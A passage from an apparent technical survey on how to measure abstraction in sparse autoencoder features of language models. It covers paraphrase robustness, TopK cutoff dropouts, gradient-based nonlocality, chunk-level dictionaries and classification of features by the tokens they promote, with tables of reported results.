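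Without the baseline, a feature with an activation of 9 on every text would appear perfectly robust. The baseline exposes this problem by making the feature's retention zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A feature that is only slightly more active on its own texts than on other texts is harder to handle, because dividing by a small difference can make retention very large or very negative.

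The shuffled text controls for words that survive the rewording. If a feature only detects "bridge" and the paraphrase keeps that word, retention is 1 for both versions and the score is 0. The table gives this and several other hypothetical cases.

| Feature | Paraphrase retention | Shuffle retention | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One word, kept in the paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 0 |
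| One word, replaced in the paraphrase | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A fixed phrase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The topic of funerals | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Very different features can therefore score near 0. The fixed-phrase feature loses all its activation in both versions, while the funeral feature keeps nearly all of it, because "coffin", "mourners" and "cemetery" still suggest a funeral in any order. Lin and colleagues treat shuffling as destroying the meaning, which is more accurate for an argument than for a topic. Reporting the two retention values separately would avoid most of the confusion.

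Among 96 features from the DeepSeek model, median robustness rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent class. So the two tests broadly agree, though they measure different failures. Both correlate modestly with how much of the preceding text a feature depends on.

### Features that drop out at the cutoff

A feature can fail a paraphrase test even if its score has not changed. This can happen in TopK dictionaries, where only the $k$ highest-scoring features can be active. Suppose $k$ is 3 and four features have scores of 9, 6, 2.1 and 2.0. The feature with a score of 2.1 is active. If rewording raises the lowest score from 2.0 to 2.2 and leaves the others alone, the feature at 2.1 now ranks fourth, so its activation drops to zero.

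Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on the original text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 features and a $k$ of 32, 64 or 128, training each of the nine combinations three times. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that each kept the meaning.

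They focused on rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 reduced the average sensitivity of these features from 0.645 to 0.497. Changing the dictionary size had little effect, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so a dictionary with better reconstruction can do worse on paraphrases.

Features become less reliable when the encoder keeps more of them. The extra places go to features with lower scores, which tend to be close together. The scores of the last feature kept and the first one rejected differed by less than 0.01 in 10% of texts with a $k$ of 32, and in 54% with a $k$ of 128. Part of the fall in sensitivity therefore comes from counting as active weak responses that a smaller $k$ would have excluded.

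The individual firings fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues sorted them into eight groups by how far their scores were above the cutoff. In the group closest to the cutoff, 94% of firings disappeared after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group.

A feature can also drop out because its own score falls below zero, with no competitor involved. When $k$ is large, the lowest scores kept are often negative, and the encoder sets those features to zero as well. The sensitivity figures include both kinds of dropout, so they don't show how much competition alone contributes.

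Other activation rules have a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues tested a public dictionary for Gemma 2 9B in which each feature has its own fixed threshold, so one feature's score doesn't affect whether another fires. Of the firings closest to the threshold, 62% dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those farthest above it. Under any rule with a cutoff, a small change in score can switch off a weak feature, but only a rule that compares features' scores can switch one off when its own score is unchanged.

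Comparing the encoder's scores before it applies the cutoff can separate these effects from a change in meaning. In the four-feature example, the score of 2.1 would show that nothing had happened. Testing only strong firings would also avoid most dropouts, but would leave out weaker responses.

### Repairing the dropouts

Huang and colleagues also added a training penalty that applies when a feature is active on a text but does not score clearly above the features just below the cutoff on the text's paraphrase. In dictionaries with 12,288 features and a $k$ of 128, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts they had not used to develop the method. Reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888, and almost as many features remained in use.

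Huang and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, training the dictionary to widen the gap at the cutoff on every text. Fewer texts then had nearly tied scores, but reconstruction error quadrupled and rare features became less sensitive. The successful repair left the gaps about the same size and changed which features stayed above the cutoff. It gave a smaller gain in Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 0.929 to 0.946, and none in Gemma 2 9B.

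In a control using unrelated text, most of the repair's improvement also appeared when the meaning was different. The share of rare features that stayed active rose from 0.690 to 0.755 on paraphrases of the original text, and from 0.452 to 0.507 on paraphrases of a different text. The gap between the two shares grew only from 0.238 to 0.248, so the repaired features are hardly better at distinguishing a paraphrase from an unrelated text. The baseline in paraphrase robustness is meant to correct this problem.

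The sensitivity values also depend heavily on the test texts. The same unmodified dictionaries scored 0.585 on the development texts and 0.467 on the new ones, a difference almost as large as the effect of raising $k$ from 32 to 128. Huang and colleagues also trained the dictionaries on individual tokens but ran them on activations averaged over each text. The comparison between values of $k$ is more reliable than any single score, because the texts and method were the same for each value.

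### What a paraphrase keeps and changes

Paraphrases usually keep some of the original words. One of Huang and colleagues' texts describes the band BIGBANG as "one of those musical entities that transcends language", and the paraphrase calls it "a musical group that surpasses language barriers". A feature that responds to the word "BIGBANG", "musical" or "language" could fire on both. The shuffled-text control helps with this, as does counting only firings whose trigger word is missing from the paraphrase.

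A paraphrase can also change the meaning. Overcoming "language barriers" is a little more specific than transcending language, and a feature that responds to the difference would be working correctly. Human reviewers can remove bad paraphrases, as they did for Huang and colleagues, but they may accept small differences in meaning that affect a narrow feature. If a paraphrase switches a feature off, one should check what it changed before concluding that the feature depends on wording.

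Paraphrasing can also change a text's style, because another language model usually writes the paraphrases. A news article or forum post may have its own rhythm, errors and slang, while GPT-4o or Gemini tends to write more uniform prose. A feature could respond to this change even if the paraphrase preserves every fact. Comparing two model-written versions of the same text would reduce the difference in style. In Ma and colleagues' study, Gemini also made the final classification, so a separate judge who did not know the activations could usefully check whether its paraphrases preserved the reasoning.

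Finally, a reworded text often has no token corresponding to the one where the feature originally fired. Ma and colleagues took the highest activation anywhere in the text, which gives a longer paraphrase more chances to activate the feature. Huang and colleagues averaged the model's activations over the text, which can hide a response to a single phrase. A feature that fires strongly on one clause could therefore pass with the maximum and fail with the average on the same pair of texts.

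## How much of the preceding text a feature depends on

Lin and colleagues introduced feature nonlocality in August 2026. It estimates how much each token influences a feature's activation, then measures how widely that influence spreads over the text. The value is low for a feature that depends on one token and high for one that draws on a whole paragraph. Unlike the injection and paraphrase tests, the calculation needs only the original text. It uses no labels, and no language model has to write or judge anything.

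### From gradients to bits

The calculation starts with a feature's strongest firings in a collection of text, usually the top 32. For each firing, Lin and colleagues take the token on which the feature fires and the 127 tokens before it, then compute the gradient of the activation with respect to each token's embedding. This gradient is how fast the activation would change if the embedding moved slightly. A single backward pass through the model gives all 128 gradients.

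The influence of position $t$ is the squared length of its gradient,

$$J_t = \left\|\frac{\partial z}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}\right\|^2,$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation at the last token and $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the embedding at position $t$. Dividing by the total turns the influences into shares, and the usual formula gives their entropy:

$$p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_s J_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

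The feature's nonlocality is the average of $H$ over its firings.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the gradients have lengths 2, 1.41, 1 and 1. The squares are about 4, 2, 1 and 1, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits, equivalent to between three and four equally influential tokens. The entropy would be 0 if one token had all the influence, and would reach its maximum of 7 bits if all 128 positions in a window had equal influence. The actual maximum is slightly lower because Lin and colleagues leave out the first position in each window, which models tend to treat unusually. They warn that this choice shifts the values, so values from different studies are comparable only if the studies handle the start of the text in the same way.

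Despite its name, nonlocality does not depend on how far back the tokens are. A feature that depends equally on the current token and one earlier token has a nonlocality of 1 bit, whether the earlier token is 1 or 100 positions back. A feature that depended entirely on one distant token would have a nonlocality of 0. The measure is closer to a count of the tokens a feature depends on than to "contextual reach", which is how Lin and colleagues describe it.

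Squaring the gradients also gives weak influences less weight. Suppose the current token has a gradient of length 1 and 100 earlier tokens each have a gradient of length 0.1. With squaring, the current token has half the influence and the entropy is 4.3 bits. Without squaring, its share falls to 9% and the entropy rises to 6.5 bits. Neither version is clearly right, and Lin and colleagues leave comparing alternative formulas to later work.

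Nonlocality measures how much of the preceding text a feature's firing depends on. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) instead measures how long a feature's signal lasts after it fires.

### What a gradient can miss

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but replacing a word is a large change. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this problem in a related method for finding the important connections inside a model. Where the model's response is locally flat, the gradient underestimates the effect of a large change. Attention is a common cause, as *AtP* (2024) shows. If an attention head gives nearly all its weight to one earlier token, a slight change to that token may hardly affect the weights, but replacing it could completely redirect the head's attention.

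Gradients can also overestimate an effect. In *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), they predicted the effect of a moderate intervention well but overestimated that of a larger one, because the model's response levelled off. Such an error affects nonlocality only if it is proportionally larger for some tokens than for others, because nonlocality depends on each token's share of the total influence.

One could check the gradients by replacing each token in turn and measuring how much the activation changes. That takes up to 128 extra runs of the model per firing, or about 4,000 for a feature with 32 firings. The gradient method already takes seven to eight hours on four high-end GPUs to scan a full dictionary, so replacing tokens would be too slow at that scale, but it would be feasible for a sample of features.

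### From "Robert" to uncertainty

The examples from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fit the idea that nonlocality rises with abstraction. A feature for people named Robert has a nonlocality of about 1 bit, and nearly all the influence falls on a single token. A feature for words that introduce relative clauses has about 3 bits, and one for expressions of uncertainty has about 5 bits, with influence spread across much of the passage. These examples illustrate the measure but don't test it, because Lin and colleagues chose them to represent the range.

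Average nonlocality in Gemma 2 2B rises through the early layers and levels off around layers 13 to 16 of 26. Lin and colleagues found a similar rise and plateau in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The pattern held for Wikipedia articles, school mathematics problems and Python code, with slightly higher values for the mathematics and slightly lower values for the code.

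The rise may not come from the features, because Lin and colleagues found that the nonlocality of the whole residual stream vector, computed without the SAE, followed broadly the same curve. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, had found a similar pattern in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. They used unsquared gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position. The median contribution of the token at that position fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 10.7% after the twelfth. The rest comes from other tokens, and a feature computed from the vector will usually depend on some of them too.

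Lin and colleagues also tested how the amount of text affects nonlocality by increasing the window on one long document from a few tokens to a few thousand. Nonlocality rose at first, then levelled off well below its maximum possible value, which suggests that additional text eventually makes little difference to most features. This supports using a fixed window of 128 tokens, although the test covered only one document.

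### Does the ranking survive a change of text?

If nonlocality is a property of the feature, features should rank in much the same order whichever texts are used. Lin and colleagues tested this with 2,000 features per layer, using up to 60 firings per feature in each of the three collections. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average over the three pairs of collections. The figures in parentheses are adjusted for the noise from using a limited number of firings.

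| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 (0.89) | 0.80 (0.84) | 0.72 (0.81) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 (0.80) | 0.71 (0.78) | 0.67 (0.75) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 (0.67) | 0.40 (0.53) | 0.44 (0.56) |

The rankings are stable in Gemma and fairly stable in Qwen. In the middle and late layers of Llama, a feature's rank depends a good deal on the text. The correlations there remain low after adjusting for noise, so noise explains only part of this dependence.

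The adjusted figures may also be slightly too high. To estimate the noise, Lin and colleagues split each feature's firings within one collection into two halves and compared the rankings. Half the firings give a noisier estimate than all of them, so this method probably overestimates the noise without a correction for the smaller samples. The standard correction would lower the adjusted figure for Llama's middle layer from 0.53 to about 0.47.

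The test also covers only features that fire often enough in all three collections, which probably excludes features for Python syntax or medieval history. The correlations therefore describe fairly general features. A specialized feature may have no meaningful value outside its own kind of text.

### Agreement with the injection and paraphrase tests

Lin and colleagues compared nonlocality with Ma and colleagues' injection test on 100 candidate reasoning features in each of four layers of the DeepSeek model. Features that responded more strongly to inserted trigger tokens tended to have lower nonlocality. The table gives the correlation for all the candidates, then two comparisons between the token-driven and context-dependent classes. The column of correct pairs shows how often a randomly chosen context-dependent feature had higher nonlocality than a randomly chosen token-driven one. Guessing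 would give 50%.

| Layer | Correlation | Correct pairs | Token-driven average (bits) | Context-dependent average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.41 | 81% | 4.03 | 4.57 |
| 11 | −0.42 | 77% | 4.13 | 4.59 |
| 12 | −0.46 | 84% | 4.19 | 4.71 |
| 19 | −0.39 | 73% | 4.38 | 4.68 |

The two classes differ by only 0.3 to 0.5 bits. Even the token-driven features average over 4 bits, equivalent to more than 16 equally influential tokens. A token-driven feature can still depend on many tokens because injection only shows that a few are enough to raise its activation. No obvious cutoff separates the classes. For example, 4.4 bits is below the context-dependent average at layer 10 but slightly above the token-driven average at layer 19, where the dictionary is also different.

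The percentages of correct pairs look better than the correlations partly because they leave out the features between the two extremes. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, correlations of this size mean that nonlocality would order about 63% to 66% of all pairs as expected.

Paraphrase robustness had a correlation of 0.27 with nonlocality across 96 features. If the two were unrelated, a correlation this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so they are probably related. The strength of the relationship is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.07 to 0.45. A correlation of 0.27 would mean that differences in one ranking account for about 7% of the differences in the other. Of two randomly chosen features, the one with higher nonlocality would also be more robust to paraphrasing about 59% of the time. That is enough to expect a difference between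 the averages of two large groups of features, but far too little to classify any one feature.

The stronger of the two results is less relevant to abstraction, because dependence on a few trigger tokens is close to what nonlocality measures. The paraphrase test has more to do with meaning, but the agreement there is weaker. Another property, such as how often a feature fires, could affect all three measures, and comparing only features with similar firing rates would help rule that out. All the candidates came from one model and from the features that best separated reasoning from other text, so the correlations might differ in a random sample of a dictionary.

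Nonlocality differs from the methods researchers already use to find reasoning features. One of these, ReasonScore, rates a feature by how much of its activation falls on words such as "wait" and "but". Its correlation with nonlocality was −0.21 across 98 features. Another method looks for features that fire more often in reasoning text than in ordinary chat. Lin and colleagues found 212 features that fired at least 100 times as often. These features averaged 5.56 bits of nonlocality, compared with 5.05 for the whole dictionary.

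### Wide context without a concept

A feature can depend on a lot of text without representing anything abstract. In several dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found a feature that is active on about 20% of tokens and most active on repetitive text, such as series of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves. A model has to compare many tokens to detect that a list is repetitive, so this feature may well have high nonlocality, though Gao and colleagues did not measure it. But the feature detects a pattern in the form of the text, whatever the text is about.

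Other features need earlier text, but only a small part of it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a family of such features in a two-layer model. One fires when "board" is likely to come next because it followed the same token earlier in the text. It almost always stays off the first time a given pair of tokens ending in "board" appears, and fires when the pair recurs. Of 586 candidates for this family, 450 passed an automatic test for the same behavior, compared with 3 of 500 features in a control group.

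If the "board" feature depended equally on the current token, that token's earlier occurrence and the "board" that followed the earlier occurrence, its nonlocality would be 1.6 bits. The value would be the same whether the earlier pair was five tokens back or a hundred. The "board" feature would score low and the repetition feature might score high, although neither represents an idea.

An abstract feature can also have low nonlocality, because one word is often enough to identify a concept. When a passage names the Golden Gate Bridge, most of the influence on a feature for the bridge may come from the three words of the name. If a passage describes the bridge without naming it, the influence should be spread across the description. The strongest firings are probably on passages that name the bridge, so the feature's average nonlocality would be low even if it recognized the bridge in every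 language. The range of nonlocality across firings would be more informative for such a feature than the average.

### Similar descriptions, different values

Lin and colleagues also tested whether features with similar written explanations have similar nonlocality. For each of six chosen features, they used a text-embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, to find the features with the closest explanations. The table shows one of the six, the uncertainty feature, whose nonlocality is about 5 bits, and its three closest matches. Each nonlocality value except the uncertainty feature's is the median over that feature's firings.

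| Explanation | Nonlocality (bits) |
|---|---|
| Conditional language and uncertainty expressions | 5.09 |
| Conditional statements and expressions of uncertainty or potential outcomes | 3.36 |
| Conditional statements and expressions of uncertainty | 3.20 |
| Conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes | 1.44 |

The explanations of these features are hard to tell apart, but the first feature depends on the equivalent of about 34 equally influential tokens, and the last on fewer than three. The first might respond to a whole passage in which the writer is unsure, while the last might respond mainly to a word such as "might". Similarly, a feature for phrases about quality and suitability had a nonlocality of 1.5 bits, but the features with the closest explanations had between 3.9 and 4.5 bits.

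Lin and colleagues describe two features that could both be explained as "beauty". One fires on the word itself, and the other fires when a description implies that a scene is beautiful. Nonlocality would separate them, which is its best use as a supplement to written explanations. Some differences between features with the same explanation could also come from poor explanations, which may omit that a feature depends on a particular word.

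Features with similar decoder directions had more similar nonlocality, even when their subjects were unrelated. The closest matches to the "Robert" feature included one for the word "once", with a nonlocality of 1.5 bits, and one for smoking and its health effects, at 1.8 bits. Nonlocality therefore seems to reflect something about how the model organizes its activations.

### What wide context can predict

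Lin and colleagues audited 25 features that an earlier method had selected for a safety defence. They found that 21 had zero nonlocality, because these features responded almost exclusively to the first position in the prompt and not to harmful content.

They also tested whether features with high nonlocality are more useful for improving a model's reasoning. At layer 19 of the DeepSeek model, they amplified the 20% of features with the highest nonlocality while the model solved problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. For comparison, they amplified the lowest 20%, a random 20%, and a single feature selected using ReasonScore.

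| Amplified features | Accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | – |
| Highest nonlocality | 91.1% | 4.6 |
| Lowest nonlocality | 90.3% | 3.8 |
| Random | 90.1% | 3.6 |
| One feature chosen by ReasonScore | 90.4% | 3.9 |

Amplifying random features gave 3.6 of the 4.6 points, so most of the gain did not depend on nonlocality. The remaining 1.0 point has a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 2.1. Lin and colleagues note that the unmodified DeepSeek model sometimes breaks down while generating an answer, unlike the other models they tested. Amplifying almost any large group of features may help simply by making these breakdowns less common.

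The gain did not carry over to those other models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, Gemma 2 9B scored 44.0% unmodified. Amplifying 20% of its layer 20 features lowered the score to 42.4% for the features with the highest nonlocality, 43.7% for random features, and 38.8% for those with the lowest nonlocality. Amplifying only 5% of features, but much more strongly, lowered it to 40.7% for the highest group and 8.3% for the lowest. Qwen3 8B scored 75.2% unmodified and between 74.7% and 75.3% when Lin and colleagues amplified its high-nonlocality features. Amplifying high-nonlocality features usually did less harm than amplifying low-nonlocality ones, but it was not reliably better than amplifying random features or changing nothing.

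What activates a feature is often a poor guide to how it affects the model's output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) examined 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They measured how closely each feature matched the tokens that activate it and how strongly it could promote related tokens in the output. Early-layer features tended to score high only on the first measure and late-layer features only on the second. Very few scored high on both. Nonlocality describes only a feature's input, so a feature could depend on a whole page of text and still have little effect on the model's output.

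## Sorting features into surface patterns and concepts

Nonlocality depends on how many tokens influence a feature, not on what they mean. Two research groups have instead sorted features into categories. One had a language model read passages on which each feature fires. The other looked only at which output words each feature makes more likely. Both look for meaningful features, but they define "meaningful" very differently.

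### Ten passages per feature

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, compared five kinds of SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5 9B. Each SAE had a dictionary of 65,536 features and was trained on the same billion tokens of text. To estimate how many features represent concepts, the team drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classify them. For each feature, this judge read ten passages on which the feature fired strongly, each from a different document. The team did not show it which SAE the feature came from or how strongly the feature had fired.

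The judge assigned each feature one of three levels:

- Level 0: no reusable rule fits at least six of the ten passages.
- Level 1: a surface rule alone, regardless of context, explains at least eight.
- Level 2: a single concept is the best explanation for at least six.

Surface rules include exact words, fixed phrases, punctuation, local syntax and named entities. A feature passes if it reaches level 2 and no surface rule alone can explain the pattern.

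In the two dictionaries trained on individual tokens, 17.2% and 16.8% of the features passed, compared with 34.8% in Mean-Chunk, a dictionary trained on averages over longer passages. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since the 95% intervals are roughly 15% to 20% for the higher of the two token figures and 32% to 38% for Mean-Chunk. But Wang and colleagues report only how many features passed, not how many of the rest follow a surface rule and how many follow no rule. Mean-Chunk may therefore have fewer surface features, fewer incoherent ones, or both.

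The thresholds also let some word-based features pass as concepts. Suppose all ten passages are about funerals and seven contain the word "funeral". The surface rule explains only those seven, so the feature passes. If eight passages contained the word, it would probably fail. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should fail however abstract it is, because the instructions count a named entity as a surface rule.

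### What changes when an SAE reads chunks

Mean-Chunk encodes and reconstructs the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens, rather than the activation at one token. Suppose a 100-token chunk about a funeral has one direction for the subject, present at every token, and an equally long direction for a word that occurs once. In the average, the subject's direction keeps its full length and the word's shrinks to a hundredth. Leaving out the subject therefore adds 10,000 times as much squared error as leaving out the word. For an SAE that reconstructs each token separately, the ratio over the whole chunk is only 100.

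The limit on active features adds to this effect. All five SAEs keep an average of 128 features active per input, but the input is one token for some and a whole chunk for others. Over 100 tokens, a token-level SAE has about 12,800 activations, many of which can represent individual words, while Mean-Chunk has 128 for the entire chunk. Averaging doesn't remove all surface patterns, though. A chunk of code contains many brackets, for example, and these still show up in the average.

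Wang and colleagues also trained an SAE called Cross-Chunk to predict the average activation of a neighboring chunk in the same document. Neighboring passages often share a subject but not their exact wording, so this should favor the subject even more. A third design, Joint-Chunk, combines both tasks. Three versions that gave extra weight to the neighbor had pass rates of 29.5% to 34.4%, no better than Mean-Chunk, so averaging probably accounts for most of the gain. The language model and layer were the same throughout, so the share of concept features can double without any change in the model.

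A separate test supports the idea that chunk-level features depend less on particular words. For each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising an earlier choice), Wang and colleagues picked the feature in each dictionary that best identified it. A language model then rewrote 100 passages of each kind twice, once keeping the reasoning but removing words such as "wait", and once keeping the words but removing the reasoning. Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages without the usual words, compared with under 5% for either token-level SAE.

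This test is harder for the token-level SAEs, because the rewrites targeted words that activated their features. The overall scores are also less impressive than the 66%. Each score averages the share of passages detected without the usual words and the share correctly ignored when only those words remain, so a feature that never fires would score 50%. The token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, as expected from features that mostly respond to the words. The three Joint-Chunk versions scored 59.2% to 64.0%, only a little better than a feature that never fires.

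### Classifying features by the words they promote

The other approach needs no passages. At its last step, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, called the unembedding, to get a score for every token that could come next. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the same matrix estimates how much the feature raises each token's score:

$$\mathbf{s}_i = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)\,\mathbf{W}_U.$$

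Here $\mathbf{W}_U$ is the unembedding and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng use these scores to classify every feature in dictionaries for three models. They call a feature semantic if it meets three criteria:

- Spelling similarity: the ten highest-scoring tokens must have similar spellings. For each pair, the similarity is 1 minus the number of single-letter edits that turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer token. "Cold" and "colder" are two edits apart, so their similarity is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.
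- Embedding similarity: the same ten tokens must have similar embeddings, measured by average cosine similarity.
- Entropy: after converting the scores of the top 100 tokens into probabilities, the entropy must be low, so that a few tokens dominate.

None of the three measures has a natural cutoff. Liu and Deng set each measure's cutoff at its median in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and used the same cutoffs for all the other layers. They also ran an input version, which compares the encoder's weights with the embeddings to estimate which tokens switch a feature on. The input version has its own cutoffs, set at an early layer.

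| Model | Pass rate, output tokens | Trend with depth | Pass rate, input tokens | Trend with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.0% | High, low, high | 24.7% | High, low, high |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.6% | High, low, high | 25.2% | High, low, high |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | Near 0 at first, over 50% at the end | 8.9% | High at first, negligible after the first third |

The average pass rates depend heavily on the cutoffs. Raising all three cutoffs from the 25th percentile to the 75th lowered the average output pass rate for Gemma 2 9B from 50.5% to 10.0%. The ranking of the layers barely changed, so the trends with depth are more informative than the averages.

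The cutoffs also differ between models. For output tokens, the entropy limit corresponds to 1.7 equally likely tokens in Gemma 2 9B and 18 in Llama. For input tokens in Gemma, the limit is almost exactly the maximum possible for 100 tokens, so tiny differences in entropy determine whether a feature passes.

Some features that these criteria classify as "semantic" don't clearly represent a concept. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature that passes promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes "your" in several languages. But a third promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exc", which have little in common except their letters. A feature that promoted "dog", "hound" and "canine" could fail, because the average spelling similarity of those words is 0.12, below the model's cutoff of 0.195. The spelling criterion favors variants of one word over different words for the same idea, which is nearly the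 opposite of what a test of abstraction should do.

Liu and Deng also checked that the features affect the words they are supposed to promote. They deleted semantic features one at a time and measured how much the score of each feature's top token changed. For comparison, they deleted a non-semantic feature of similar size that fired at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. This confirms that the weights predict an effect on the output, but there was no particular reason to expect the comparison feature to affect that token. The test also doesn't show whether the promoted tokens share a meaning.

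### Why low entropy can mean two things

Liu and Deng treat low entropy as a sign of meaning, whereas Heap and colleagues expected token entropy to rise as features become more abstract. These views are compatible because Heap and colleagues measured the variety of tokens that activate a feature, while Liu and Deng measured the variety of tokens it promotes.

Suppose a feature fires equally on eight words, including "coffin", "mourners" and "cemetery", and makes "funeral" much more likely to come next. Its input entropy is 3 bits. If "funeral" gets 90% of the output probability and "burial" gets 10%, its output entropy is only 0.47 bits, because it promotes mainly one word. The one-layer model's feature for "the" in mathematical prose has the opposite pattern. It fires on one word, so its input entropy is 0, but it promotes "denominator" and other mathematical terms.

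Low output entropy doesn't imply abstraction either. A feature that fired only on "San" and promoted only "Francisco" would have low input and output entropy, but it would represent little more than a common pair of words.

The directions that a feature reads and writes can also differ. In Gemma 2 9B, their cosine similarity averages about 0.8 but is about 0.55 in early layers, and in Llama it is lower throughout. This difference matters when researchers amplify features to change a model's output. Arad and colleagues found that features with a strong measured effect on the output worked much better for this than features that only matched the tokens they fired on.

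Classifying features by the input they respond to can even reverse the trend with depth. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used SAE features to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. GPT-4 sorted the features of GPT-2 XL by the tokens that activate them, shown with a few words of context. The share labeled semantic rose from 8% in layer 0 to 41% in layer 24, then fell to 22% in layer 44. The share based on surface form fell from 55% to 5%. In Gemma, by contrast, Liu and Deng found the fewest semantic features in the middle layers. The two studies used different models, but they also defined semantic features differently. A middle layer could easily have many features that respond to meaning and few that promote a particular word.

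### How far to trust the judges

Humans checked Guo and colleagues' classification more thoroughly than the others. Two graduate students in computational linguistics labeled 500 features from layer 24, 100 from each of GPT-4's five categories. Guo and colleagues report that the students disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of the 500 features and 11% of the semantic ones, but the published table of labels gives 21% and 18%. Applying the table's error rates to the whole layer would reduce the semantic share from 41% to about 36%.

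An error of that size would not explain the gap of nearly 18 points between Mean-Chunk and the token-level dictionaries, unless the judge made different errors for each. It might have, because a feature trained on chunks may fire on passages with a common subject, which could bias the judge toward finding a concept. Wang and colleagues report no human labels for their census. Giving the judge ten passages from ten different features would show how often it finds a concept where there is none.

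A second language model is a weaker check than a person. When Claude 3 Opus relabeled 200 of Guo and colleagues' features, it agreed with GPT-4 about the semantic category more closely than the students had. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.87 for Claude and 0.78 for the students. The closer agreement could come from biases the language models share, although the samples also differed.

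Liu and Deng compared their classification with the judgments of Llama 3 70B and got an average kappa of 0.83. This probably overstates the agreement, because they tested only features that met all three criteria or none, leaving out those that met one or two, which are the hardest to classify. They also gave the model only the top five tokens from the same list that the criteria use, so it could confirm that the tokens looked related, but not that the feature responds to a related idea in text. For a human check, Liu and Deng informally inspected samples of features as they set the cutoffs.

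Small differences in the judge's instructions can change a feature's category. Liu and Deng told their judge to count "Pull", "PULL" and "pulled" as one coherent meaning, but under Wang and colleagues' instructions, a feature for those words would be a surface pattern. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) gives US states and cities as an example of a clear concept, although Wang and colleagues list named entities as surface rules.

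Demou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each feature separately for meaning and for surface form, and labeled a feature as semantic or surface only if one score was above 0.7 and the other below 0.3. In a dictionary of 16,384 features covering several layers of Gemma 2 2B, 405 were labeled semantic and 6,624 surface, and the remaining 57% got neither label. They warn that inexpensive judge models are not always reliable for this task, because the answer often depends on whether a shared grammatical role also carries a shared meaning.

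The choice of passages matters too, especially for borderline features. If a concept fits half of a feature's strong activations, ten chosen at random will include at least six matches 38% of the time, and this rises to 85% if the concept fits 70% of them. Many such features would change category if the judge read another ten passages. Repeating the census with new passages would show how stable the individual labels are. Including weaker activations would test whether a concept still fits when the feature is less active.

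## Comparing layers, models and dictionary sizes

Two researchers comparing the same two layers can reach opposite conclusions if they measure abstraction differently. Four invented features show how much their results can differ. The digit feature fires on the token "7" in any text. The politeness feature fires on French words that address one person formally, such as "vous" and "votre", but not on a "vous" that addresses a group. The betrayal feature fires on accounts of betrayal in many wordings and languages. The repetition feature fires on any repetitive text.

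The scores are also invented, but each follows from what the feature does. Translation overlap describes a whole layer, so for each feature the table instead uses the share of translations on which it stays active.

| Measure | Digit 7 | Politeness | Betrayal | Repetition | Most abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token feature | Yes | No | No | No | All but the digit |
| Token entropy (bits) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | Repetition |
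| Language entropy (0 to 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | Digit, repetition |
| Translations on which it stays active | 98% | 0% | 80% | 90% | Digit |
| Response to token injection ($d$) | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Repetition |
| Paraphrase robustness | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Betrayal |
| Nonlocality (bits) | 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | Repetition |
| Judge finds a concept | No | No | Yes | No | Betrayal |

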